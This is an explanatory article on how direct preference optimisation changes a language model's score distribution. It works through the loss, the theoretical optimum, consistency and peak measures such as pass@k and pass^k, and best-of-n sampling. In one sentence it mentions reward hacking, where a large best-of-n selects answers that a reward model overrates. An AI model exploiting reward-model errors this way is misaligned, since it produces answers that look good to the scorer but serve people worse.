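# How direct preference optimisation changes a model's score distribution: consistency and peak performance

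## What is a score distribution, and what does direct preference optimisation do?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another AI model has marked one answer as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then trains the language model by trial and error to earn high ratings from it. DPO needs neither the second model nor the trial and error. Developers still use it. In *Lecture 6* of his course on training models from feedback, Lambert lists Olmo 3, SmolLM3, Nemotron 3 and LFM2, all from 2025, as models with a stage of DPO or a close variant.

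DPO often raises a model's average score. An average can rise because bad answers become rarer, the best answers get better, or both. Telling these cases apart requires the score distribution, which is the spread of scores a model earns over repeated answers to one prompt, over a set of prompts, or over both.

### Why one prompt gets many answers

A language model works on tokens, which are chunks of words. Given a prompt and whatever text it has produced so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software around the model draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

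$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, $y_t$ is its $t$-th token, and $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before it. A three-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has a probability of 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. An answer of several hundred tokens has a tiny probability, so two runs on the same prompt rarely produce the same answer word for word, and their scores may differ too.

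A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, and higher settings make unlikely tokens more likely to be drawn. Changing the temperature can therefore change the score distribution without any training. Rafailov and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using GPT-4 to compare each model's summary with one written by a person. Their DPO model won about 61% of comparisons at temperature zero. A model trained with PPO, the standard reinforcement learning method, won 57% at its best temperature, which was also zero, but at high temperatures its win rate could fall to that of the base model. The DPO model's win rate fell much less. This is consistent with DPO having made bad answers less likely, though a win rate averaged over many prompts is only indirect evidence of that.

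### What supervised fine-tuning does to the probabilities

Training changes the probabilities the software draws from. Before DPO, developers usually run supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The SFT loss, which training is designed to reduce, is $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for each example, where $\theta$ is the model's adjustable weights. The loss shrinks as the example answer becomes more probable. Since the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one, the other answers together become less probable.

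SFT uses no bad examples. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) points out that this limits how well SFT can teach a model to tell a better answer from a worse one. A nearly right answer and a dreadful one both count only as different from the example.

### The DPO loss

In the original recipe, developers draw two answers per prompt from the SFT model and have someone pick the better one. They then make two copies of the SFT model. One copy stays frozen and serves as the reference model. The other trains on this loss:

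$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

Here $g$ is a log-ratio, which compares an answer's probability in the two copies:

$$g(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The other symbols are:

- $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ the chosen answer (the "winner") and $y_l$ the rejected answer (the "loser").
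- $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over it.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen reference model.
- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that the developer sets in advance.

The term $g(y_w)$ is positive if the chosen answer has become more probable since the start of training and negative if it has become less probable, and $g(y_l)$ measures the same thing for the rejected answer. The loss falls when the chosen answer's probability has gained more, in proportion, than the rejected answer's. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between $g(y_w)$ and $g(y_l)$ into a probability that the chosen answer would win a comparison.

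At the first step the two copies are identical, so $g$ is 0 for both answers, $\sigma(0)$ is one half, and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of a chosen answer and halves that of its rejected partner. With $\beta = 1$, the loss on that pair drops to 0.22, so further change can reduce it only a little. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss only falls to 0.63 after the same shift, and training keeps pushing the two probabilities apart.

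The parameter $\beta$ controls how close the trained model stays to the reference model. Smaller values let it move further away but risk overfitting the preference data. Rafailov and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 5 in one set of experiments. The parameter comes from the older reinforcement learning objective, where it sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. That objective has an exact solution, which is the starting point for the theory of how DPO changes the distribution.

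The loss depends on how far each answer's probability has moved from its value under the reference model, so the loss on a pair can fall while the model still gives the rejected answer the higher probability. The reference model is initially the SFT model, but it can be replaced between rounds of training. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, trained a model to reconstruct a text from another model's internal activity, and ran DPO for up to six rounds. In each round they sampled eight candidates per input, scored them, built new pairs, and used the previous round's model as the new reference. Over several rounds, the model could therefore drift further from the SFT model than it would in a single round with the same $\beta$.

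Each training step pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down. The push is strongest on pairs that the model ranks the wrong way round, relative to the reference, and it weakens as the model learns to separate the two answers. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

However, the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. It does not directly constrain the chosen answer's probability, and it does not constrain answers outside the pair at all. Yin and colleagues give an example in which the reference model assigns probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 to three possible answers. The only preference pair marks the first answer as better than the second. SFT on the first answer, taken to its limit, gives probabilities of 1, 0 and 0. DPO can reach zero loss with 0.2, 0 and 0.8. The chosen answer is then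 less likely than it was under the reference model, and most of the probability is on the third answer, which was not in the preference pair.

Whether this is a good result depends on the third answer's score, which doesn't affect the pair, the loss or the final probabilities. If the first answer scores 8, the second 2 and the third 5, the average rises from 5.3 to 5.6, the model stops giving the worst answer, and the chance of getting the best one falls from 30% to 20%. If the third scores 9 instead, the average rises from 7.3 to 8.8, which is higher than the 8 that SFT would give.

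### Three kinds of spread

Reports of a "stable" or "low-variance" model can refer to any of three things.

Ask a model the same question ten times and the scores will vary. This is spread between repeated answers to one prompt, and it is the kind that a user meets on pressing "try again". Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls it prediction noise. Now take the average score on each prompt and compare prompts with one another. These averages vary as well, because some questions are harder than others, and Wang calls this data noise. The two add up exactly:

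$$\text{total variance} = \text{variance between prompt averages} + \text{average variance within a prompt}$$

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) uses the same split to work out how far to trust a benchmark score. Collecting more answers per question reduces the uncertainty from the within-prompt part, but only adding more questions reduces the uncertainty from the between-prompt part.

A hypothetical coin-flipping model has a 50% chance of solving each problem, while an all-or-nothing model always solves the same half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have an average accuracy of 50% and the same total variance, so a benchmark that takes one answer per question cannot distinguish them. The coin-flipping model's variance comes entirely from differences between repeated answers to the same prompt, and the all-or-nothing model's comes entirely from differences between prompts.

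The remaining kind of spread is between training runs. A random seed fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples, so the same recipe with a new seed gives a somewhat different model. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. The three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. All three answered the same questions at temperature zero, so neither random sampling of answers nor the choice of questions explains the gap. The usual error bar for a test of that size, ±3.4 points, covers only chance in the choice of questions.

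That experiment used SFT, and DPO may vary less between training runs. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points over three seeds, with the same base model each time. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares five sequences of training stages on three models, also with three seeds, and finds that DPO generally makes the results less sensitive to the seed. Three runs give only a rough estimate of spread. Agreement between runs helps a developer decide whether an improvement is real, but it is no evidence that one finished model answers the same prompt equally well twice, because a training recipe could produce nearly the same erratic model every time.

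### Floor, top and the measures between them

In some tasks, an automatic check marks each answer right or wrong, for example by running a set of tests that a program must pass. In other tasks, a judge (a person or another model) grades each answer.

With graded scores, the floor is the low end of the score distribution. We can measure it by a low quantile, such as the score that only a tenth of answers fall below, or by the expected worst of $k$ answers. The top, or peak performance, is the high end, measured by a high quantile or the expected best of $k$ answers. Consistency is how reliably repeated attempts at the same prompt score well, so a model that scores 3 out of 10 every time is predictable but not consistent in this sense. A consistent model can still have high output diversity, which is how much repeated answers differ in meaning or form. For example, it could prove a theorem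 correctly in ten different ways.

For tasks with right or wrong answers, pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct, and pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) defines coverage as the share of problems that a model solves at least once in a given number of attempts. Pass@k averaged over a set of problems measures the same thing. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) set the standard way of estimating pass@k.

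Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that *all* $k$ attempts succeed. Yao, Shinn and colleagues proposed it in *τ-bench* (2024), a test in which a model plays a customer service agent for a shop or an airline. An airline needs its agent to rebook each passenger correctly on the first try. *Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which trains models to reason with the help of a logic solver, uses pass^4 as its main measure of reliability for similar reasons.

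The two measures can differ widely. *AgentWorld* (2026) describes an agent that succeeds in eight trials out of ten. The usual formulas give it a pass@8 of 100% and a pass^8 of 2.2%. The second figure is an unreliable estimate because it comes from only ten trials, but even an agent with a true success rate of 80% would succeed in all of eight independent attempts only about 17% of the time.

Both measures also depend on how difficulty varies between problems. The coin-flipping model has a pass@4 of 94% and a pass^4 of 6%, while the all-or-nothing model scores 50% on both. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves that, with average accuracy held fixed, a wider spread of difficulty can only lower coverage. A wider spread has the opposite effect on pass^k, and the effect can be large. In the *τ-bench* results, GPT-4o solved about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt and had a pass^8 of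 about 25%. If it had had the same 61% chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been 2%. Most of the 25% came from tasks that the model could do nearly every time.

### Ten scores, two ways to gain 0.9

Suppose a judge grades ten answers to one prompt and gives them 2, 3, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 8, for a mean of 6.0. One round of training produces a "trimmed model", which mainly loses the worst answers and scores 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 8. A different round produces a "shifted model", which adds 0.9 to every original score. The figures in the table assume independent draws, with each of a model's ten scores equally likely.

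| | Original | Trimmed | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.0 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Standard deviation | 2.0 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| Worst score | 2 | 5 | 2.9 |
| Best score | 8 | 8 | 8.9 |
| Expected worst of four | 3.8 | 5.9 | 4.7 |
| Expected best of four | 7.7 | 7.8 | 8.6 |

The two trained models have the same mean score. The trimmed model has a much higher floor, but only the shifted model has a higher best score than before training. The trimmed model's expected best-of-four score still rises slightly, from 7.69 to 7.75 before rounding, because it gives fewer bad answers and four draws are therefore a little more likely to include an 8. A small gain in best-of-four therefore doesn't prove that the model can write a better answer than it could before.

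It also matters that all ten answers were to the same prompt. If each had answered a different prompt, the scores of 2 and 3 might only reflect two hard prompts. The trimmed model might then have learned to handle those prompts, while its answers to any one prompt still varied as much as before.

The equal means leave out most of what matters to someone who uses the first answer they get. Suppose this person can't use an answer that scores below 6. The original model gives a usable answer seven times in ten, and the trimmed model nine times. The shifted model still gives one only seven times in ten, because its gain raises a 5 only to 5.9. Someone who draws many answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, a practice known as best-of-n, would much rather have the shifted model, because they discard the bad answers anyway.

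Best-of-n helps only if the person can tell which answer is best. Brown and colleagues had one model attempt real software repairs from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark, where automatic tests identify a working fix. The share of problems solved rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. They also tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics without such a check. Increasing the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.4%. But when majority voting or a learned scoring model chose the final answer, the largest improvement in accuracy was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

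## What change in the distribution does the theory predict?

DPO takes its target from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which searches for the model with the highest average reward that still stays close to the reference model. The reward $r(x,y)$ is a number for how good answer $y$ is. For one prompt, the objective is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

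The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the new model's answers. It is zero if the new model is identical to the reference model, and it grows as the new model concentrates on answers the reference model rarely gives.

### The optimum is a reweighted reference model

The objective has exactly one best solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

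That is, multiply each answer's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then divide by the total, $Z(x)$, so that the probabilities add up to one. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a short proof. Taking logarithms of the formula gives $r=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z$. Putting this into the objective leaves

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

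The first term is the same for every model. The KL term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum.

The three answers from the previous section have reference probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 and scores of 8, 2 and 5. If the scores are used as rewards and $\beta=3$, the best answer gets a weight of $e^2\approx7.4$ relative to the worst, and the middle one gets $e^1\approx2.7$. After rescaling to sum to 1, the probabilities are 59%, 5% and 36%, and the average score rises from 5.3 to 6.6.

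DPO reaches this target through the Bradley–Terry model of how people choose, which assumes that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 is therefore preferred about 73% of the time. Rafailov and colleagues replaced each reward with $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z$. The $Z$ terms cancel because $Z$ depends only on the prompt, which both answers share. This leaves the difference of log-ratios used in the DPO loss, so fitting the preferences also fits the optimal model.

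Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that $\pi^*$ minimises the DPO loss but isn't the only model to do so, because the loss doesn't fix the probabilities of answers outside the preference pairs, as the previous section described. In that section's example, training on one pair could cut the best answer's probability to 20%, whereas $\pi^*$ raises it to 59% here. The predictions below are for $\pi^*$, and real training departs from it in several ways.

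### How fast the mean and the variance change

Write $\tau=1/\beta$ for the strength of the reweighting, so that $\tau=0$ is the reference model. Let $m$ be the mean reward at strength $\tau$ and $V$ the variance. Differentiating the formula for $\pi^*$ shows what a slight increase in $\tau$ does to each answer:

$$\frac{d\pi^*(y)}{d\tau}=\pi^*(y)\,\big(r(y)-m\big)$$

Answers above the current mean gain probability and answers below it lose probability, in proportion to their distance from it. Multiplying both sides by $r(y)$ and adding up over all answers gives the change in the mean, and doing the same with $(r(y)-m)^2$ gives the change in the variance:

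$$\frac{dm}{d\tau}=V,\qquad \frac{dV}{d\tau}=\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[(r-m)^3\big]$$

The average cubed distance on the right is the third central moment. It is negative when the distribution has a long tail of low scores and positive when it has a long tail of high ones. These are standard facts about exponential reweighting. *BRAT* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves the equation for the mean in integrated form and confirms it numerically on sampled answers to mathematics and programming problems.

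A variance can't be negative, so the mean reward never falls as $\tau$ grows. It also can't rise on a prompt where every answer earns the same reward, and such prompts are common. When Zhou and colleagues scored 48 answers per problem from Qwen3-8B, all 48 scores were the same on 106 of 128 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and on 73 of 128 from the harder MATH set.

Zhou and colleagues found that, for rewards between 0 and 1, multiplying the starting variance by $\tau$ gives a badly wrong estimate of the gain once $\tau$ reaches about 2. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) report in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that developers typically set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, which puts $\tau$ between 10 and 100. At those values, the variance will usually have changed a great deal from its starting value.

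The ten judge scores from the previous section illustrate the effect. Their variance is 4.0, and the two lowest scores, 2 and 3, make their third central moment negative (−6.6). With $\tau=0.3$, the shortcut predicts a gain of 1.2 points. The exact gain is 0.9, because the variance falls to 2.1 as $\tau$ rises from 0 to 0.3.

The mean is then 6.9, the same as for the trimmed and shifted models, so the three can be compared directly. Reweighting raises the expected worst of four answers from 3.8 to 5.3, compared with 5.9 for the trimmed model and 4.7 for the shifted model. It raises the expected best of four from 7.7 to 7.9, compared with 7.8 for the trimmed model and 8.6 for the shifted model. On these scores, the theoretical optimum mostly improves the worst answers.

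These predictions assume that the measured score is the reward $r$, or increases linearly with it. If a judge gives some other score $s$, the same derivation shows that the mean of $s$ changes at a rate equal to its covariance with $r$. The average score can therefore fall even under perfect optimisation, if the judge's grades are negatively correlated with people's preferences.

### Narrower, wider or only shifted

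A normal distribution is symmetric, so its third central moment is zero. Reweighting one with variance $\sigma^2$ produces another normal distribution with the same variance and a mean higher by $\tau\sigma^2$. Every quantile rises by that amount, so the objective itself does not make scores more consistent.

Suppose that most answers score near the maximum of 10, with a long tail of lower scores. For simplicity, assume the shortfall from 10 follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 2. Reweighting with $\tau=0.5$ halves the average shortfall, so the mean score rises from 8 to 9 and the standard deviation falls from 2 to 1. The 5th percentile rises from 4.0 to 7.0, but the 95th percentile rises only from 9.90 to 9.95 because it is already near the maximum.

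If most answers are mediocre and a few are excellent, the third central moment of the scores is positive, so reweighting widens the distribution at first. If scores have a maximum, they can't spread past it, so strong enough reweighting narrows the distribution.

The same pattern holds when answers are scored only as right or wrong. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, reweighting multiplies the odds of a right answer by $e^{\tau}$. With accuracy $p$, the variance is $p(1-p)$ and the third central moment is $p(1-p)(1-2p)$, which is positive below 50% accuracy and negative above it. As $\tau$ increases, the variance therefore rises until accuracy reaches 50% and falls after that. The table shows the effect of multiplying the odds by four, which corresponds to $\tau\approx1.39$.

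| Accuracy before and after | Variance | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% → 17% | 0.05 → 0.14 | 19% → 53% | 0% → 0.1% |
| 20% → 50% | 0.16 → 0.25 | 59% → 94% | 0.2% → 6% |
| 50% → 80% | 0.25 → 0.16 | 94% → 99.8% | 6% → 41% |
| 80% → 94% | 0.16 → 0.06 | 99.8% → 100% | 41% → 78% |

On a problem that starts at 20%, pass@4 gains 35 points and pass^4 gains 6. On a problem that starts at 50%, the gains are reversed. So an experimenter who sees consistency rise and coverage stay flat may simply have chosen problems that the model could already solve half the time.

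With $\beta=0.1$ the multiplier is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Accuracy would then rise to 96% on a problem that the reference model solves once in a thousand attempts, but stay at zero on a problem it never solves. This turns the coin-flipping model of the previous section into something close to the all-or-nothing model, so nearly all the remaining variance is between prompts.

### Best-of-n as a comparison

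Best-of-n also favours high-scoring answers, and its effect on the distribution is easy to calculate. If $F(s)$ is the probability that one answer scores at most $s$, then the best of $n$ independent answers scores at most $s$ with probability $F(s)^n$, because all $n$ must score at most $s$. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, use this to derive the exact probability of each answer under best-of-n.

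For $n=4$, the 5th percentile of best-of-four scores is the score at which $F^4=0.05$, so $F=0.47$, close to the median of single answers. The median of best-of-four is at the 84th percentile of single answers, and its 95th percentile is at the 98.7th. If single-answer scores are standard normal, the 5th percentile rises by about 1.58 standard deviations, the median by 1.00 and the 95th percentile by 0.59.

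Best-of-four is a comparison case, not DPO's optimum, which would shift a normal distribution without changing its shape. The last column of the table shows exponential reweighting with $\tau$ chosen to match best-of-four's mean.

| | Single answer | Best-of-four | Exponential reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 5th percentile | −1.64 | −0.07 | −0.62 |
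| Median | 0 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| 95th percentile | 1.64 | 2.23 | 2.67 |

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, explain the difference by showing that both methods multiply the reference probability by a weight that rises with reward. For best-of-n the weight is $nF(r)^{n-1}$, which depends only on an answer's rank and cannot exceed $n$, so best-of-four can make an outstanding answer at most four times as likely. The exponential weight depends on how much better the answer is, so an outstanding answer can gain far more.

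Which method is better depends on what is being maximised. Gui and colleagues measure success by win rate, the chance that a new answer beats one from the reference model. They show that best-of-n comes very close to the highest win rate possible for a given KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues prove that best-of-n's win rate is at most $n/(n+1)$, or 80% for $n=4$. They also show that the usual formula for the divergence, $\log n-(n-1)/n$, is only an upper bound. For example, if half of all answers are right, best-of-n fails with probability $1/2^n$ and its true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$ for any $n$.

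For normal scores, the formula is accurate and gives a divergence of 0.64 for best-of-four. Exponential reweighting with the same divergence has a higher mean (1.13 against 1.03) but a slightly lower win rate (79% against 80%). Win rate depends only on rank, so raising a terrible answer to a middling one adds nearly fifty percentage points to its chance of winning, while moving an answer from the 99th to the 99.9th percentile adds less than one, even if the new answer is much better. Maximising win rate therefore gives little incentive to improve answers that are already near the top.

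A recent disagreement about best-of-n stems from this distinction. An earlier analysis found best-of-n suboptimal for expected true reward when the reward model makes errors. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) argue that expected reward means little when people supply only comparisons, and prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ is optimal for win rate. They agree that a large $n$ leads to reward hacking, where best-of-n selects answers that the reward model overrates.

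Other work emphasises the similarity between best-of-n and exponential reweighting. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, prove that the two methods' average rewards converge as answers get longer. The proof assumes that the model draws each token independently and that the reward is a sum over tokens, neither of which is realistic. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) also needs strong assumptions to approximate best-of-n by an exponential reweighting whose $\beta$ depends on $n$. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) applied exponential weights to pools of 8,192 sampled answers per prompt. Average true reward followed the same growth curve as under best-of-n. But similar averages don't imply similar lowest scores. For normally distributed scores, best-of-n narrows the distribution as $n$ grows, while exponential reweighting with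 the same mean leaves its spread unchanged.

### Answers the reference model never gives

$\pi^*$ multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a weight, so an answer that the reference model never gives still has zero probability. The mean reward of $\pi^*$ therefore can't exceed the reward of the best answer the reference model can produce. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which the KL penalty is switched off and the optimal model gives only the highest-reward answer in the reference model's support (the set of answers it can produce).

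Strictly, this support limit rules out almost nothing, because a language model gives almost every string of tokens some positive probability. In practice, very low probability is the bigger obstacle. Suppose that an excellent answer has a reference probability of $10^{-40}$ and every other answer has the same lower reward. At $\beta=0.1$, the excellent answer would have to win roughly 9,999 out of 10,000 comparisons to become about as likely as all the others together. The preference data would also have to include this answer, and nobody would ever find it by sampling from the reference model.

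Direct preference optimisation can make a moderately rare answer common if it is usually preferred to the alternatives. Suppose an answer appears once in a thousand draws from the reference model and wins two out of three comparisons against any alternative. At $\beta=0.1$, its odds rise by a factor of $2^{10}=1{,}024$, which brings its probability to just over one half. The chance that ten draws include it rises from about 1% with the reference model to 99.9% with the optimal model.

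The best score in a small sample can therefore jump even if training makes no new answers possible. Anyone who compares the best of ten answers before and after training would see a higher peak, and for most users this would be a real increase. But ten draws are too few to show whether the reference model could already produce the top answer, because it would take about 3,000 draws from that model to have a 95% chance of seeing it once.

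### Sharpening: the model's own probabilities as the reward

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) offers a theory of how a model can improve without outside feedback. It starts from the premise that such training can't create information the model lacks, but can make existing knowledge easier to reach. The paper defines sharpening as any process that shifts a model towards answers it already rates highly. In the version it analyses, the rating is the answer's own log-probability, $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$.

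Putting this reward into the formula for $\pi^*$ gives a model whose probabilities are proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1+1/\beta}$. Likely answers become more likely, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, the probability of the most likely answer approaches one. This is equivalent to lowering the temperature over whole answers rather than token by token.

Sharpening makes a model's output more repeatable whether or not its most likely answers are good. With $\beta=1$, the probabilities of the three answers change from 30%, 20% and 50% to 24%, 11% and 66%. If the answers score 8, 2 and 5 respectively, the average score rises from 5.3 to 5.4, and both the best and worst answers become less likely.

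Huang and colleagues give evidence that likelihood and quality often go together. For seven models on six tasks, they drew 50 answers per question and kept the one to which the model assigned the highest likelihood. This often beat greedy decoding (a single answer at temperature zero). In samples from Phi-3.5-Mini on the MATH problems, correct answers also had noticeably higher likelihoods than incorrect ones. In their theory, success depends on how much probability the original model gives to high-quality answers, although training that deliberately explores unusual answers can reduce this dependence.

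Unlike pure sharpening, DPO can promote an answer that is unlikely under the reference model, because its preference pairs add outside information about which answers are better. In the ideal case, though, both methods only redistribute probability among answers that were already possible under that model.

### Preferences that always go one way

The optimal model amplifies people's preferences. Slocum and colleagues analyse two answers that are equally likely under the reference model. If 80% of people prefer one of them, then at $\beta=0.1$ the optimal model gives it 99.9999% of the time, because the 4-to-1 odds are raised to the power $1/\beta$, and $4^{10}$ is about a million. Even a preference of 55 to 45 becomes 88 to 12. If the two answers are nearly equal in quality, the score distribution barely changes while output diversity drops sharply.

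When everyone prefers the same answer, the amplification has no limit. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the Bradley–Terry model can produce a preference of exactly 100% only if the reward gap is infinite. The formula for $\pi^*$ then gives the losing answer a probability of zero for every value of $\beta$, so the penalty no longer keeps the model close to the reference.

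Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two log-ratios in the DPO loss. If preferences split 80/20, the average loss is lowest at the finite value $\beta\Delta=\log 4$. If they split 100/0, the loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, which keeps falling as $\Delta$ grows and so has no minimum.

Unanimous preferences are common in the data, even when people disagree. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues note that a true preference of 80% can easily look like 100% when only a few people have compared the answers. Three people would all pick the favourite about half the time, and a single label always looks unanimous. If each pair has one label, the ideal solution eliminates every rejected answer. When the label is right, this removes a bad answer and raises the low end of the score distribution. But when the true preference is 80%, one label in five goes to the less popular answer, and the ideal solution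 then eliminates the answer that most people would have chosen.

Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback happens to prevent this. Its separately trained reward model never outputs infinite rewards, and developers often regularise it, so the gap in reward between two answers stays finite and the KL penalty still limits how far the model moves. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimisation (IPO), which uses the probability of winning as the reward in place of its log-odds. Since that probability lies between 0 and 1, one answer's odds against another can grow by at most a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, even when the preferences are unanimous. Developers who keep standard DPO can also stop training long before any probability reaches zero.

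## Why does real training depart from the theoretical optimum?

Training would reach $\pi^*$ if it had enough comparisons to rank every answer and could set each answer's probability separately. In practice, training uses a few pairs per prompt, and each step changes weights that all answers share. Most studies of these effects track the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. They don't score repeated answers to the same prompt, so changes in the lowest or highest scores must be inferred from how probability shifts among answers.

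### Does the loss push harder on the rejected answer?

Write $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ for the current probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, and $\Delta$ for the difference between their log-ratios, as before. The slopes of the loss are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_w}=-\frac{c}{\pi_w},\qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_l}=\frac{c}{\pi_l},\qquad c=\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\beta\Delta)\big)$$

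If the chosen answer has a probability of 10% and the rejected one 1%, the DPO loss is ten times as sensitive to a small change in the rejected answer's probability as to the same change in the chosen answer's. Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, measure each probability relative to its starting value. On that scale, the loss is equally sensitive to both answers at the first step and becomes more sensitive to the rejected one as training separates them. They infer that DPO teaches a model to avoid bad answers more readily than to produce good ones, which would raise the lowest scores and leave the highest almost unchanged. Their argument is theoretical and includes no experiments.

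The slopes alone don't support this inference, because training changes the model's weights and can't move a probability directly. The slopes with respect to $\log\pi_w$ and $\log\pi_l$ are $-c$ and $+c$, which are equal in size throughout training. Ren and Sutherland (2024) derive the same equal and opposite pushes in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. If a step raises $\log\pi_w$ by 0.1 and lowers $\log\pi_l$ by 0.1, a chosen answer at 10% rises to 11.05% and a rejected answer at 1% falls to 0.90%, so the chosen answer gains about eleven times what the rejected one loses.

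Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, give the general formula for a small step with learning rate $\eta$:

$$\Delta\pi_w\approx\eta c\,\pi_w\big(\|u_w\|^2-u_w\!\cdot u_l\big),\qquad \Delta\pi_l\approx-\eta c\,\pi_l\big(\|u_l\|^2-u_w\!\cdot u_l\big)$$

Here $u_w$ and $u_l$ are the directions of weight change that raise the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers fastest. Each answer's probability changes in proportion to its current value, so a rejected answer that is already rare can lose very little. The chosen answer loses probability when the overlap $u_w\cdot u_l$ is larger than $\|u_w\|^2$, because lowering the rejected answer's probability then lowers the chosen answer's by more than the direct update raises it.

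One asymmetry does remain, because the chosen answer's probability can't exceed 1, while the rejected answer's log-probability can fall without limit. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) points out that training can therefore minimise the loss by pushing the rejected answer's probability towards zero, whatever happens to the chosen answer's. A one-word answer that starts at 20% can become at most five times as likely, so a large margin has to come mainly from making the rejected answer less likely. Long answers start with such tiny probabilities that the limit of 1 hardly matters.

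### One margin for two probabilities

As the three-answer example in the first section showed, DPO can reach zero loss while the chosen answer loses probability. *C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls the problem underspecified because it puts one constraint on two unknowns, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. In the paper's example, the reference model gives the chosen answer a probability of 2% and the rejected answer 1%, $\beta$ is 1, and the target is a 10-in-11 chance that the chosen answer wins. Any model that makes the chosen answer 20 times as likely as the rejected one fits perfectly. That includes a model with probabilities of 40% and 2%, which doubles the rejected answer's probability, and one with 0.4% and 0.02%, which cuts the chosen answer's probability by four-fifths.

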